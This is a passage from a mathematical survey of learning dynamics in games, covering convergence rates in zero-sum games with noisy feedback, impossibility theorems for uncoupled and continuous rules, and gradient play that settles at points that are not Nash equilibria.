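Another fix is a fading penalty like the one for monotone games. Under exponential weights, the player multiplies its log-odds by $1 - \gamma\tau$ before each update, which pulls its strategy towards equal probabilities. In matching pennies, this pull outweighs the outward push if $\gamma$ is less than about $2\tau$. In most games, though, the pull leaves a gap of order $\tau$ from equilibrium, so $\tau$ has to shrink over time.

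Cai and colleagues turn the averages themselves into the current strategies. Each player runs an ordinary learning rule privately and plays the running average of its outputs. The private rule needs to know what each action would have earned against the opponent's latest private output, but the opponent is playing an average too. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, the player can recover the missing vector:

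$$v(t) = t\,\bar v(t) - (t-1)\,\bar v(t-1),$$

where $\bar v(t)$ is the payoff vector it observes in round $t$. If an action earned 0.1 in round 2 and 0.2 in round 3, for example, it would have earned 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 against the opponent's third private output. With optimistic exponential weights as the private rule, the gap is at most of order $(\log d)/T$ in every round, where $d$ is the number of actions.

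### Why an opponent near equilibrium is hard to learn from

With one noisy reward per round, this simple form of optimism no longer works. In the calculation for matching pennies, the pull towards equilibrium reduces the squared distance by a fraction $\gamma^2$ per round, while noise adds $2\gamma^2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the payoff estimates. The squared distance therefore settles near $2\sigma^2$ however small the steps are. Shrinking the steps over time does not help either. If $\sum\gamma_t^2$ is finite, as the classical conditions require, the total pull is also finite and play stops short of the equilibrium.

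Other rules do better, but Fiegel and colleagues found a limit that applies to all of them. They use a family of games in which the row player pays the column player one unit with these probabilities:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| **Bottom** | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The column player's equilibrium strategy is to play each side half the time, whatever ε is. The row player should choose Top with probability $1/(2-6\varepsilon)$, which is 0.59 for ε = 0.05 and 0.43 for ε = −0.05. If the row player knows the size of ε but not its sign, any single strategy leaves a gap of at least $|\varepsilon|/2$ in one of the two possible games, so the row player has to learn the sign.

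If the column player chooses Left with probability $1/2+\delta$, the row player's average losses are

$$\text{Top: } \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\delta}{3} - 2\delta\varepsilon, \qquad \text{Bottom: } \tfrac12 - \tfrac{\delta}{3}.$$

The sign of ε affects only the term $2\delta\varepsilon$. When the column player is exactly at equilibrium, δ is zero, so the row player's losses contain no information about the sign. If the column player is close to equilibrium but not at it, the row player can learn the sign, but slowly, because the sum of $(\delta_t\varepsilon)^2$ over the rounds must first reach a constant.

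If the column player always played Left (δ = 1/2), the row player could detect an ε of order $T^{-1/2}$ after $T$ rounds. This is the rate for averages, whose convergence doesn't restrict play in any single round. Last-iterate convergence requires δ to shrink, because the gap is at least $|\delta|/3$ when ε is zero. If the gap must fall as $t^{-c}$, then $\delta_t$ must fall at that rate too, so the sum of $\delta_t^2$ grows as $T^{1-2c}$ and the smallest ε the row player can detect is of order $T^{-(1/2-c)}$. The remaining gap is of the same order, so $1/2 - c$ must be at least $c$, which means $c$ can be at most 1/4.

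The theorem states that no rule can keep the root-mean-square gap below $t^{-1/4}/236$ in all these games, even if the gap only has to stay below that level after some late round. The players may share a random seed. The only restriction is that neither player's strategy may depend on the column player's draws. This does not hurt the column player, because its equilibrium strategy is the same in all these games.

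### Two exponents from the same theorem

Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics*, cite Fiegel and colleagues for a lower bound of $T^{-1/3}$. This does not contradict the $T^{-1/4}$ above, because the full theorem covers a range of error measures. For the norm

$$\|\mathrm{Gap}\|_p = \big(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Gap}^p]\big)^{1/p}, \qquad 0 < p \le 2,$$

the bound is of order $T^{-1/(2+p)}$. The expected gap has $p=1$ and the exponent 1/3, while the root-mean-square gap has $p=2$ and the exponent 1/4.

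The expected gap can fall faster than the root-mean-square gap because rare, large deviations raise it less. Suppose that in round $t$, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, the column player plays Left for certain, and otherwise it plays its equilibrium strategy. The expected gap and the expected value of $\delta_t^2$ are then both of order $t^{-1/3}$. The sum of $\delta_t^2$ over $T$ rounds therefore grows as $T^{2/3}$, so the row player can detect an ε of order $T^{-1/3}$. The root-mean-square gap falls only as $t^{-1/6}$ under this plan.

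The $T^{-1/4}$ limit also applies to high-probability guarantees. This is because a bound on the gap that fails with probability at most the bound squared also limits the root-mean-square gap to the same order. Ignoring constants, players need about 10,000 rounds to reduce the gap of their average strategies to 0.01. For their current strategies, they need a million rounds to reduce the expected gap to 0.01 and 100 million to guarantee a gap of 0.01 with high probability.

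### Rules that reach the limit

Fiegel and colleagues match the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, with a rule that separates exploration from exploitation. In some rounds both players explore by running one round of EXP3-IX, a variant of EXP3 that slightly shrinks its reward estimates to limit their variance. In the other rounds they play the average of EXP3-IX's past strategies. To minimise the root-mean-square gap, they explore in round $t$ with probability $t^{-1/2}$. After a million rounds they have explored about 2,000 times, so the gap of the average is of order $1/\sqrt{2000} \approx 0.02$. To minimise the expected gap, they explore more often, with probability $t^{-1/3}$.

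Both players must explore in the same rounds, so they need to share a random number at the start. They also have to compute an average almost every round, which last-iterate convergence was supposed to make unnecessary.

The second rule of Fiegel and colleagues, a regularised EXP3, avoids both problems. With a constant pull $\tau$, the expected squared distance from the regularised equilibrium is at most of order $1/(\tau^2 t)$. The players are therefore typically within about $1/(\tau\sqrt t)$ of that equilibrium, which has a gap of order $\tau$. Setting $\tau = t^{-1/4}$ balances the two errors and gives a total error of order $t^{-1/4}$.

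But $\tau$ is constant, so the players must know the final round $T$ in advance to choose it. With $T$ at 100 million, the bound is about 0.01 in the last round and 0.1 after a million rounds. Before round 10,000 it guarantees nothing. Fiegel and colleagues tried shrinking $\tau$ over time but could not prove convergence, because the regularised equilibrium may approach the true one too slowly when an equilibrium strategy never uses some action.

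*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* solves this by changing the regulariser to $-\sum_a\log x_a$, whose main advantage is how it handles rare actions. Suppose a player with a step size of 0.1 takes an action that has probability 0.001 and loses 1. Importance weighting divides the loss by the probability, giving an estimate of 1,000. Exponential weights would then reduce the action's probability by a factor of $e^{100}$, but the log-barrier reduces it by a factor of only about 1.1, because the same small probability that inflates the estimate also makes the barrier steeper.

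The players use steps of order $t^{-3/4}$ and a pull that fades as $t^{-1/4}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof does not track the distance to the regularised equilibrium, which moves as the pull fades. It follows the squared size $U_t$ of the players' slopes in the regularised game, which is zero at that equilibrium. Roughly,

$$U_{t+1} \le \Big(1 - \frac{1}{t}\Big)U_t + C\,t^{-3/2},$$

so $U_t$ falls as $t^{-1/2}$ and the slopes as $t^{-1/4}$. The resulting bound on the gap holds with high probability in every round at once, and the players need neither a shared seed nor a known horizon.

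Playing running averages still works, but it converges more slowly. The player no longer observes its payoff vector and must estimate it, and the formula that recovers $v(t)$ multiplies any estimation error by $t$. Cai and colleagues therefore divide play into phases. In phase $t$, the players keep their strategies fixed for about $d\,t^4$ rounds and choose at random with probability $1/t$. Each action then gets at least about $t^3$ trials, which reduces the error to $t^{-3/2}$, small enough for the proof. The gap in phase $t$ is of order $1/t$, but reaching that phase takes about $d\,t^5$ rounds, so the gap after $k$ rounds is of order $(d/k)^{1/5}$. This bound also holds with high probability in every round.

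The log-barrier bound falls faster with the number of rounds $t$ than the bound for running averages, but it grows faster with the number of actions $d$. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, found that the log-barrier bound is $d^2t^{-1/4}$, so reaching a gap of $g$ takes about $d^8/g^4$ rounds, compared with $d/g^5$ for running averages. With ten actions, the log-barrier bound is better only for gaps below $10^{-7}$. These are worst-case bounds, and the log-barrier paper conjectures that its constants are reasonable in practice.

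### Results for other kinds of feedback

Maiti and colleagues prove a $k^{-1/4}$ rate, with high probability, for games in which two players choose points $x$ and $y$ from compact convex sets and the payoff is $\langle x, Ay\rangle$. In their algorithm, too, players use running averages in phases, but phase $t$ lasts only about $t^3$ rounds. The phases can be shorter because the feedback has no noise. In half the rounds a player uses its average strategy, and in the other half it moves a fraction $t^{-2}$ of the way from that strategy towards a test point. It then divides the difference between the two kinds of reward by $t^{-2}$. The opponent's test moves are equally small, so they add only a bounded error after the division.

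Measurement noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ would grow to about $t^2\sigma$, and the phases would be far too short to average it out. By the same calculation, players could average out the noise with moves of size $1/t$ and phases of $t^5$ rounds, but the rate would drop to $k^{-1/6}$. The result also does not carry over to matrix games in which players see only the reward from one draw. Maiti and colleagues leave open the best possible rate for their own setting.

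Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, avoid regularisation by using the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics:

$$\dot x_a = [v_a - u]_+ - x_a\sum_b\,[v_b - u]_+.$$

Here $v_a$ is the average payoff of action $a$, $u$ is the player's overall average payoff, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. An action that beats the average gains probability even if the player has never used it. Half the sum of the squared excesses $[v_a - u]_+$, written $\Gamma$, falls at least as fast as $1/(2\tau^2)$ after time $\tau$. With steps of size $t^{-2/3}$, the accumulated time $\tau$ grows as $t^{1/3}$, so without noise $\Gamma$ falls as $t^{-2/3}$ and the possible gains fall as $t^{-1/3}$.

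Noise adds a bias that small steps cannot remove. If an action earns the average payoff and its measured excess is $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ with equal probability, the positive part of that excess averages $\sigma/2$ instead of zero. The expected $\Gamma$ therefore falls as $t^{-2/3}$ only until it reaches a floor proportional to $\sigma$. With probability one, $\Gamma$ eventually stays at or below $\tfrac12(K-1)\sqrt{K}\,\sigma$ for a player with $K$ actions.

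Zhang and Stella also assume that players see a noisy payoff for every action. If a player in matching pennies estimated these payoffs by importance weighting instead, $\sigma$ would be at least $\sqrt2$ and the bound on $\Gamma$ at least 1. That allows a gain of 1.4 in a game where the largest possible gain is 2. In their experiments, the rule adapted quickly when payoffs changed, but a competing regularised method sometimes ended closer to equilibrium when payoffs were fixed.

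Seeing the opponent's actions removes the obstacle behind the lower bound. In the family of games above, the row player could record its losses against Left and Right separately and learn ε even when the column player is exactly at equilibrium. Companies that can see each other's prices are in this position. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* obtains a gap of order $d^2t^{-1/2}$ by estimating the payoff table and solving a log-barrier version of the estimated game at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Mixing the best current estimate with uniform exploration gives only $t^{-1/4}$. Zhang improves the bound to $\sqrt{d/t}$, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. With ten actions and a target gap of 0.1, this reduces the number of rounds needed from on the order of a million to on the order of a thousand.

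| Rule | What a player needs | Gap after $t$ rounds | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore or exploit (Fiegel and colleagues) | Own noisy reward, shared seed | $t^{-1/3}$ or $t^{-1/4}$ | In expectation or root mean square |
| Regularised EXP3 (Fiegel and colleagues) | Own noisy reward, known final round | $t^{-1/4}$, at the final round only | Root mean square |
| Fading log-barrier (*Optimal last-iterate convergence*) | Own noisy reward | $d^2t^{-1/4}$ | High probability, every round |
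| Running averages in phases (Cai and colleagues) | Own reward | $(d/t)^{1/5}$ | High probability, every round |
| Running averages over convex sets (Maiti and colleagues) | Exact payoff of the chosen strategies | $t^{-1/4}$ | High probability, every round |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash (Zhang and Stella) | Noisy payoff of every action | $t^{-1/3}$, down to a noise floor | Rate in expectation, floor with probability one |
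| Phased exponential weights (Zhang) | Own noisy reward, opponent's action | $(d/t)^{1/2}$ | High probability, every round |

The $t^{-1/4}$ rate also extends to zero-sum Markov games, in which the players' actions determine both their rewards and which of several payoff tables, called states, they face next. The players must estimate future rewards while they learn, and they visit some states much less often than others. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, each player keeps a running estimate of every state's value but changes the values it uses for learning only after play has left every state at least once. It also limits the size of each change and lets the log-barrier fade more slowly when the estimates lag behind. The bound holds with high probability in every round and improves on the previous rate under the same conditions, which was slightly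 slower than $t^{-1/9}$. The proof assumes that play reaches every state within some bounded expected time, whatever fixed strategies the players use, so it does not cover games in which the players can avoid a state forever.

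## What no rule can guarantee when players do not know each other's payoffs

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's own payoffs determine the opponent's, but in most other games they reveal little or nothing about anyone else's. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proved that this lack of information prevents a large class of learning rules from guaranteeing convergence to Nash equilibrium, even in games with only one equilibrium.

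### The rules the theorem covers

Hart and Mas-Colell consider rules in continuous time of the form

$$\dot x_i = F_i(x;\, u_i),$$

where $x$ lists the current strategies of all players and $u_i$ is player $i$'s own payoff function. These rules are deterministic. They have no memory, because only the current strategies enter, and they are uncoupled, because no other player's payoff function does. $F$ must have continuous first derivatives, and at the equilibrium all eigenvalues of its Jacobian must have negative real parts. The last condition excludes rules that approach the equilibrium more slowly than exponentially.

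The class is otherwise broad. A player may know its own payoff at every joint action and see the others' mixed strategies exactly, and it need not try to increase its payoff.

The theorem concerns a game with a single equilibrium. If a family includes all games with nearly the same payoffs as this one, no rule in the class leads to equilibrium from every starting point in every game of the family. In a single known game, the players can move straight towards the equilibrium $x^*$ by following $\dot x = x^* - x$. But $x^*$ generally depends on everyone's payoffs, so this rule is not uncoupled across a family of games.

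### Three players who want to differ

One of the two proofs uses a game that Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player $i$ earns $a_i$ if it shows heads and the next player shows tails, 1 if it shows tails and the next player shows heads, and 0 if they match. All the $a_i$ are close to 1.

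Let $x_i$ be player $i$'s probability of heads. Heads earns $a_i(1-x_{i+1})$ and tails earns $x_{i+1}$, so player $i$ is willing to mix only if $x_{i+1} = a_i/(1+a_i)$. There is no pure equilibrium, because three players in a circle cannot all differ from the next one. Nor can just some of them play pure strategies, since a pure strategy gives the player who wants to differ from it a pure best reply, and so on around the circle. The only equilibrium is therefore

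$$x_1^* = \frac{a_3}{1+a_3}, \qquad x_2^* = \frac{a_1}{1+a_1}, \qquad x_3^* = \frac{a_2}{1+a_2}.$$

Player 1's equilibrium strategy depends only on player 3's payoffs. If $a_3$ rises from 1 to 1.1, player 1 should raise its probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.524, even though its own payoffs have not changed.

The proof turns this into a contradiction in four steps.

1. Start with all $a_i = 1$, so that the equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2).
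2. Change only $a_3$, to $y/(1-y)$. The equilibrium moves to $(y, 1/2, 1/2)$, and the rule has to rest there, so $F_1 = 0$ at that point.
3. Player 1's payoff function is the same in both games, so $F_1$ is also zero at $(y, 1/2, 1/2)$ in the original game. This holds for every $y$ near 1/2, which means that player 1's movement does not respond to small changes in its own strategy.
4. The same argument applies to the other two players. The Jacobian therefore has zeros on its diagonal, its eigenvalues add up to zero, and they cannot all have negative real parts.

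The diagonal is zero here because one uncoupled rule is required to work in all the neighbouring games, whereas for the replicator equation, the cause was the players' indifference.

By changing $a_2$ as well, Hart and Mas-Colell show that player 1 cannot respond to player 3's strategy either. The Jacobian then has only three nonzero entries, and its eigenvalues are the cube roots of their product. Unless the product is zero, at least one of them has a positive real part. Under exponential weights, each nonzero entry is −1/2, so the eigenvalues are −1/2 and $1/4 \pm 0.43i$. Near the equilibrium, play spirals outward, and each turn multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by about 38.

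### Strictness does not help with continuous actions

In a finite game, regularised learning keeps players at a strict equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell's other example shows that strictness is not enough to keep them there when actions are continuous. Two players each choose a point in a disk, and near the centre each wants to be at twice the other's position. The only equilibrium has both players at the centre, and it is strict.

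Suppose player 2 is at a point $y$ near the centre. Player 1 cannot rule out that $y is$ player 2's favourite point whatever player 1 does. In that game the equilibrium is $(2y, y)$, so the rule must bring player 1 to $2y$. By the same reasoning, it must bring player 2 to twice player 1's position. When both adjust at once, each player's move towards its own target pushes the other's target further away.

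Along a single line through the centre, if both players correct their errors at rate $k$, the Jacobian is

$$J = k\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $k$ and $-3k$. Each player's adjustment would be stable if the other stood still, but together they are unstable. The example needs a disk because on a line segment this game would have further equilibria. In the disk, a rotation away from the centre removes them.

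Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the information players need to recognise a Nash equilibrium does not guarantee that they can reach one. In the static theory, strategies form a Nash equilibrium if every player knows the current strategies and its own payoffs, and responds optimally. An uncoupled rule can use exactly this information.

### Seeing less cannot help

A player with noisy bandit feedback has less information. Under a memoryless rule, its change of strategy after a round depends on its current strategy, the action it drew and the reward it measured. If the distribution of the noise does not depend on the others' payoffs, the average of this change over the draws and the noise is a function $F_i(x; u_i)$ of only the joint strategy $x$ and the player's own payoff function $u_i$. If $F_i$ is smooth, the theorem applies to the differential equation that play follows. Under the conditions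 given earlier, noise then drives players away from an unstable equilibrium.

Over many rounds, a player's rewards contain some information about the others' payoffs, because those rewards depend on how the others react, but the player needs memory to use this information.

### A game that defeats every continuous rule

One might expect the difficulty to vanish if players knew each other's payoffs. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that for a strong notion of convergence it does not. Their theorem covers all deterministic rules that move the joint strategy continuously, whatever the players know. It uses this game of Kohlberg and Mertens:

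| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **B** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **C** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six cells are equilibria: (A, A), (A, C), (B, C), (B, B), (C, B) and (C, A). Each cell differs from the next, and the last from the first, in only one player's action. That player can mix the two actions without giving either player a reason to deviate, so the equilibria form a closed loop with six sides.

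Milionis and colleagues require three things of a rule. Every Nash equilibrium must be a rest point. Some continuous function $V$ of the joint strategy must decrease along every path outside the set of equilibria. $V$ must also be constant on each connected piece of that set, so here it must be constant on the whole loop.

The proof uses the Conley index, a tool from topology, but the idea is simple. The space of joint strategies has no holes, so one can stretch a surface across the loop. If a rule met all three requirements, it would eventually carry the whole space, including this surface, into a thin tube around the loop. The loop would not move, because its points are rest points. The surface would then span the loop while lying entirely inside the tube, which is impossible because the loop runs around the tube's hole.

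Every path may still converge. Milionis and colleagues discuss a rule on a disk under which each point $(x, y)$ moves straight up at speed $1 - x^2 - y^2$. Every path ends on the boundary circle, so if the circle were the set of equilibria, every path would converge to an equilibrium. But a small nudge inward from the lowest point of the circle sends play to the top. $V$ would have to fall along this path but have the same value at both ends, which is impossible. The theorem excludes rules that converge without letting small disturbances carry play from one part of a connected set of equilibria to another.

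The example also depends on exact ties. Against B, for instance, all three of a player's actions earn 0. Almost all games are nondegenerate, which roughly means that they have no such ties. These games have an odd number of isolated equilibria, and Milionis and colleagues give a rule for them that meets all their requirements. The players fix one equilibrium in advance and move straight towards it, at a speed proportional to the total amount they could gain by deviating. The distance to the chosen equilibrium serves as $V$.

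Accepting approximate equilibria does not always avoid the impossibility. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, call a joint strategy an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium if nobody can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. In a longer version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) found by computer that the example's $\varepsilon$-equilibria still form a ring for $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.09, though the hole closes before 0.12. The impossibility therefore extends to all games with payoffs close enough to these, including nondegenerate ones. But it requires every approximate equilibrium to be a rest point, and few learners would have reason to meet that condition.

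### Convergent rules that are too hard to compute

To move straight towards an equilibrium, the players must first find one. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that this is the real obstacle. They ask whether a convergent rule can be locally tractable, which means that a computer can work out the next step from any joint strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game. The number of steps may be enormous. Their answers use the following classes of problems:

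- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which it can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time.
- RP contains the yes-or-no problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm solves, with a bounded chance of missing a "yes" and none of a false "yes".
- PPAD contains the problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium.
- PLS contains the problems that reduce to making improvements until none is left.
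- CLS contains the problems that belong to both PPAD and PLS.

The Impossibility Conjecture of Biggar and colleagues is that if a locally tractable rule converged to Nash equilibria in every game, then P would equal PPAD. Such a rule would only need each path to converge to some equilibrium, which is much less than the topological theorem requires. Most computer scientists expect P to differ from PPAD, NP from RP, and PPAD from CLS.

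They prove results of this kind for three sorts of rule. The first is the straight-line rule, whose direction at a single point gives a line that contains an equilibrium. On that line, the equilibrium conditions of a two-player game become quadratic inequalities in one variable, which are easy to solve. One query would therefore be enough to find an equilibrium, so if the rule were locally tractable, P would equal PPAD.

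The second rule cuts the space of strategies into slabs, each with its own equilibrium, and blends the directions near the borders so that the motion is continuous. If there is only one equilibrium, play heads straight for it from everywhere. If there are several, because of the blending, the direction at a random point almost never leads exactly to one of them. Querying the direction at one random point would therefore reveal whether the equilibrium is unique. Deciding this is NP-hard, so local tractability would imply NP = RP.

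The third result covers any convergent rule with a locally tractable function $V$ that either increases at every step or decreases at every step until play reaches equilibrium. If such a rule existed, finding a Nash equilibrium would belong to PLS, because following the rule amounts to making improvements until none is left. PPAD would then equal CLS. The proof assumes that the computer represents strategies with a limited number of digits and that play reaches an equilibrium after finitely many steps.

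No tractable $V$ was known when Biggar and colleagues published the conjecture in February 2026, so it was still open. The difficulty is that even if each step is quick to compute, the path may be exponentially long, so a tractable rule would not immediately give a fast way to compute equilibria. Biggar and colleagues also show that a common style of proof is unlikely to work. Such a proof treats the rule as a black box, queries its step at a limited number of points, and computes an equilibrium from the answers.

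An adversary can answer every query with a tiny step of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics. Outside small balls around the queried points, the adversary's rule jumps directly to an equilibrium. This rule converges everywhere and agrees with all the answers. The questioner could have computed those answers alone, so they contain no new information, and if P differs from PPAD, the questioner fails in some games.

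### Ways around the theorems

Each way around Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem drops one of its assumptions, but may still leave the topological theorem in force.

| Way around | Assumption dropped | Does the topological theorem still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra internal variables | Movement depends only on current strategies | In some cases, under further assumptions about the memory |
| Random search | The rule is deterministic | No |
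| A restricted class of games | The rule works in every nearby game | Only if the class includes games like the one above |
| Knowing the others' payoffs | The rule is uncoupled | Yes |
| Aiming for correlated equilibrium | The goal is a Nash equilibrium | No |

A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play in which no player gains by deviating after learning their own part. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria, and suggest that some coordination has to enter through either the equilibrium concept or the rule.

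### Rules with internal variables

*Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* studies players who keep additional variables $z_i$ alongside their strategies:

$$\dot x_i = f_i\big(x_i,\; p_i + \phi_i(p_i, z_i)\big), \qquad \dot z_i = g_i(p_i, z_i).$$

Here $p_i$ lists the average payoff of each of player $i$'s actions, and $\phi_i$ is a correction that can be zero when payoffs are constant, so that equilibria remain rest points.

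Anticipation is one such correction. The player keeps a variable $z_i$ that follows its payoffs $p_i$ with a lag, according to $\dot z_i = \lambda(p_i - z_i)$, and adds $\gamma\lambda(p_i - z_i)$ to these payoffs. If $\lambda$ is large, $\lambda(p_i - z_i)$ is close to the rate at which the payoffs are changing, so the player responds to the payoffs it expects $\gamma$ units of time from now.

In Jordan's game, this turns an eigenvalue $\mu$ into approximately $\mu/(1-\gamma\mu)$. With $\gamma = 2$, the eigenvalues $-1/2$ and $1/4 \pm 0.43i$ become $-1/4$ and $-1/4 \pm 0.43i$, so play spirals inward. The rule is still uncoupled, and the players' strategies still contribute only zeros to the diagonal of the Jacobian. But each $z_i$ adds a diagonal entry of $-\lambda$, so the eigenvalues no longer sum to zero.

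The paper proves that, for every finite game with an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium that meets a regularity condition, some rule of this kind makes the equilibrium locally asymptotically stable. The same rule still works if the payoffs change slightly. In a bandit version, players estimate $p_i$ by importance weighting, and play converges to the equilibrium with positive probability if the constants suit the game. In Jordan's game, for instance, $\gamma$ must lie between about 1 and 4 when $\lambda$ is large. The players do not use each other's payoffs, but whoever sets the constants needs to know something about the game.

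No single rule or choice of constants works for all games. The paper proves this with pairs of four-player games in which each player has the same payoff table in both games but may face a different opponent. In one game, player 1's payoff depends on player 2, player 2's on player 3, player 3's on player 4, and player 4's on player 1. In the other, players 1 and 4 face each other, and so do players 2 and 3. The Jacobians of the two games differ by an odd number of column swaps, so their determinants have opposite signs. Exponential stability in both games would require all eigenvalues of both Jacobians to have negative real parts, which would give the determinants the same sign. A smooth rule can therefore be exponentially stable at the mixed equilibrium of at most one of the two games.

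A rule that holds players at a mixed equilibrium can also make them play badly in other situations. For a coordination game in which both players earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, the paper gives a rule that stabilises the mixed equilibrium, where each earns only 1/2 on average. But if player 1 uses its part of this rule when action A always earns 1 and action B always earns 0, it ends up playing B. The paper proves that, for replicator and gradient-type rules, stabilising this equilibrium requires at least one player's internal variables to be unstable when run on their own. Stabilising a mixed equilibrium of a zero-sum game with a gradient-type rule does not require this instability.

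### Random search and typical games

In Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, players who see each other's actions, remember the last two rounds and experiment at random reach a pure equilibrium with probability one in any game that has one. For players who do not see each other's actions, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, cite Babichenko's result that no rule based only on a player's own rewards leads to pure equilibria in almost all games that have them, though some such rules lead to approximate equilibria.

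One can also stop requiring a rule to work in every game. Two-player zero-sum games, potential games and monotone games all have uncoupled rules that converge, but these are special classes. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) study typical games in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*. They consider games without ties and count them by how the players rank the outcomes. They draw an arrow from one joint action to another whenever a single player can make the change by switching to its best reply. A game is connected if it has a pure equilibrium and a path of arrows leads from every joint action that is not a pure equilibrium to every pure equilibrium.

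Among games with $n$ players and at least one pure equilibrium, the share that is not connected is at most $e^{-cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$, as long as no player has more than about $\sqrt{n/\log n}$ actions. Many rules converge in potential games, but the share of these games is at most $e^{-cn2^n}$, again for some constant $c > 0$. Results for potential games therefore cover almost none of the games that have a pure equilibrium.

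In a connected game, a very simple rule is enough to reach a pure equilibrium. In each round, every player independently either keeps its action or switches to its best reply to the others' last actions, with fixed probabilities. From any joint action, there is some chance that these switches will lead the players to a pure equilibrium, where they then stay. They therefore reach an equilibrium with probability one, but Johnston and colleagues do not bound how long this takes.

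## Stable points that are not Nash equilibria

In a connected game, the best-reply rule can only stop at a pure Nash equilibrium, because anywhere else some player still has a better reply. Other learning rules can settle at points that are not equilibria. Mazumdar and colleagues studied players who follow the slopes of their own costs, and determined whether every stable point is a Nash equilibrium and whether every Nash equilibrium is stable.

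### A player held at its own worst point

Take two players who choose numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ to minimise the costs

$$f_1 = x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2, \qquad f_2 = -\tfrac12 x_2^2 - 2x_1x_2.$$

Each moves against its own slope, so $\dot x_1 = -2x_1 - 2x_2$ and $\dot x_2 = 2x_1 + x_2$. The only rest point is the origin. The Jacobian of the slopes is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with trace 1 and determinant 2, so its eigenvalues are $0.5 \pm 1.32i$. For players who minimise costs, positive real parts mean stability. Play spirals into the origin and loses about 90 per cent of its distance with every turn.

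But the origin is not a Nash equilibrium. When player 1 stays at 0, player 2's cost is $-\tfrac12 x_2^2$, which is highest at $x_2 = 0$, so player 2 could lower its cost by moving in either direction.

Player 1's reaction keeps player 2 near zero. Suppose player 2 drifts to $x_2 = 0.1$. Its own slope pushes it further out, but player 1 now lowers its own cost by making $x_1$ negative. Once $x_1 < -x_2/2$, the term $-2x_1x_2$ dominates player 2's slope, and player 2 turns back. In continuous time, $x_2$ peaks at about 0.118 and returns to zero after 1.8 units of time.

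This works only if player 1 reacts fast enough. If player 2 takes steps more than twice as large as player 1's, the trace changes sign and play spirals outward.

Noise in the rewards does not help player 2 escape, because it leaves the average movement unchanged. Player 2 could discover its position by comparing its average cost at small displacements with its cost at zero, but estimating the slope does not involve this comparison. With displacements of 0.1, the difference is only 0.005. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, player 2 would need tens of thousands of rounds to detect the difference, and player 1 would have to stay still throughout.

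If actions must lie between −1 and 1, the game has no pure equilibrium. Player 2 always prefers one of the two ends, player 1 then moves to the opposite end, and player 2 wants to switch. The game has a mixed equilibrium in which player 1 plays 0 and player 2 plays −1 or 1 with equal probability. Player 2's cost is −0.5 there, compared with 0 at the point where gradient learning settles.

### General, zero-sum and potential games

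Players who follow slopes notice only small changes, so Mazumdar and colleagues work with local Nash equilibria, where no player gains by a small change of its own action. They also assume that each player's cost curves strictly upward at the equilibrium and that the Jacobian has no eigenvalue of zero. Their answers differ by type of game. (The paper numbers the two questions one way in its introduction and the other way in its results, so the table follows the content of the propositions.)

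| Games | Is every stable point a Nash equilibrium? | Is every Nash equilibrium stable? |
|---|---|---|
| General | No | No |
| Two-player zero-sum | No | Yes |
| Potential | Yes | No |

The example above also covers the zero-sum row. Adding $\tfrac12 x_2^2$ to player 1's cost and $-x_1^2$ to player 2's makes the costs sum to zero. Neither player can influence the term added to its own cost, so all slopes stay the same and the origin is still stable.

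Equilibria of zero-sum games are stable because the Jacobian has the form $\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ -b & d \end{pmatrix}$, where $a$ and $d$ are positive at an equilibrium. The two terms with $b$ cancel, however strongly the players affect each other, so half the squared distance from the equilibrium changes at rate $-(ax_1^2 + dx_2^2)$. The result doesn't cover matching pennies because each player's payoff is linear in its own action, so $a$ and $d$ are zero and play circles the equilibrium.

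When two players each choose one number, a stable point can be non-Nash only if the off-diagonal entries have opposite signs, because one player must move toward the other while the other moves away. In a potential game these entries are equal, so it has no such point. More generally, stable points of a potential game are local minima of the potential, where no player can gain by a small change.

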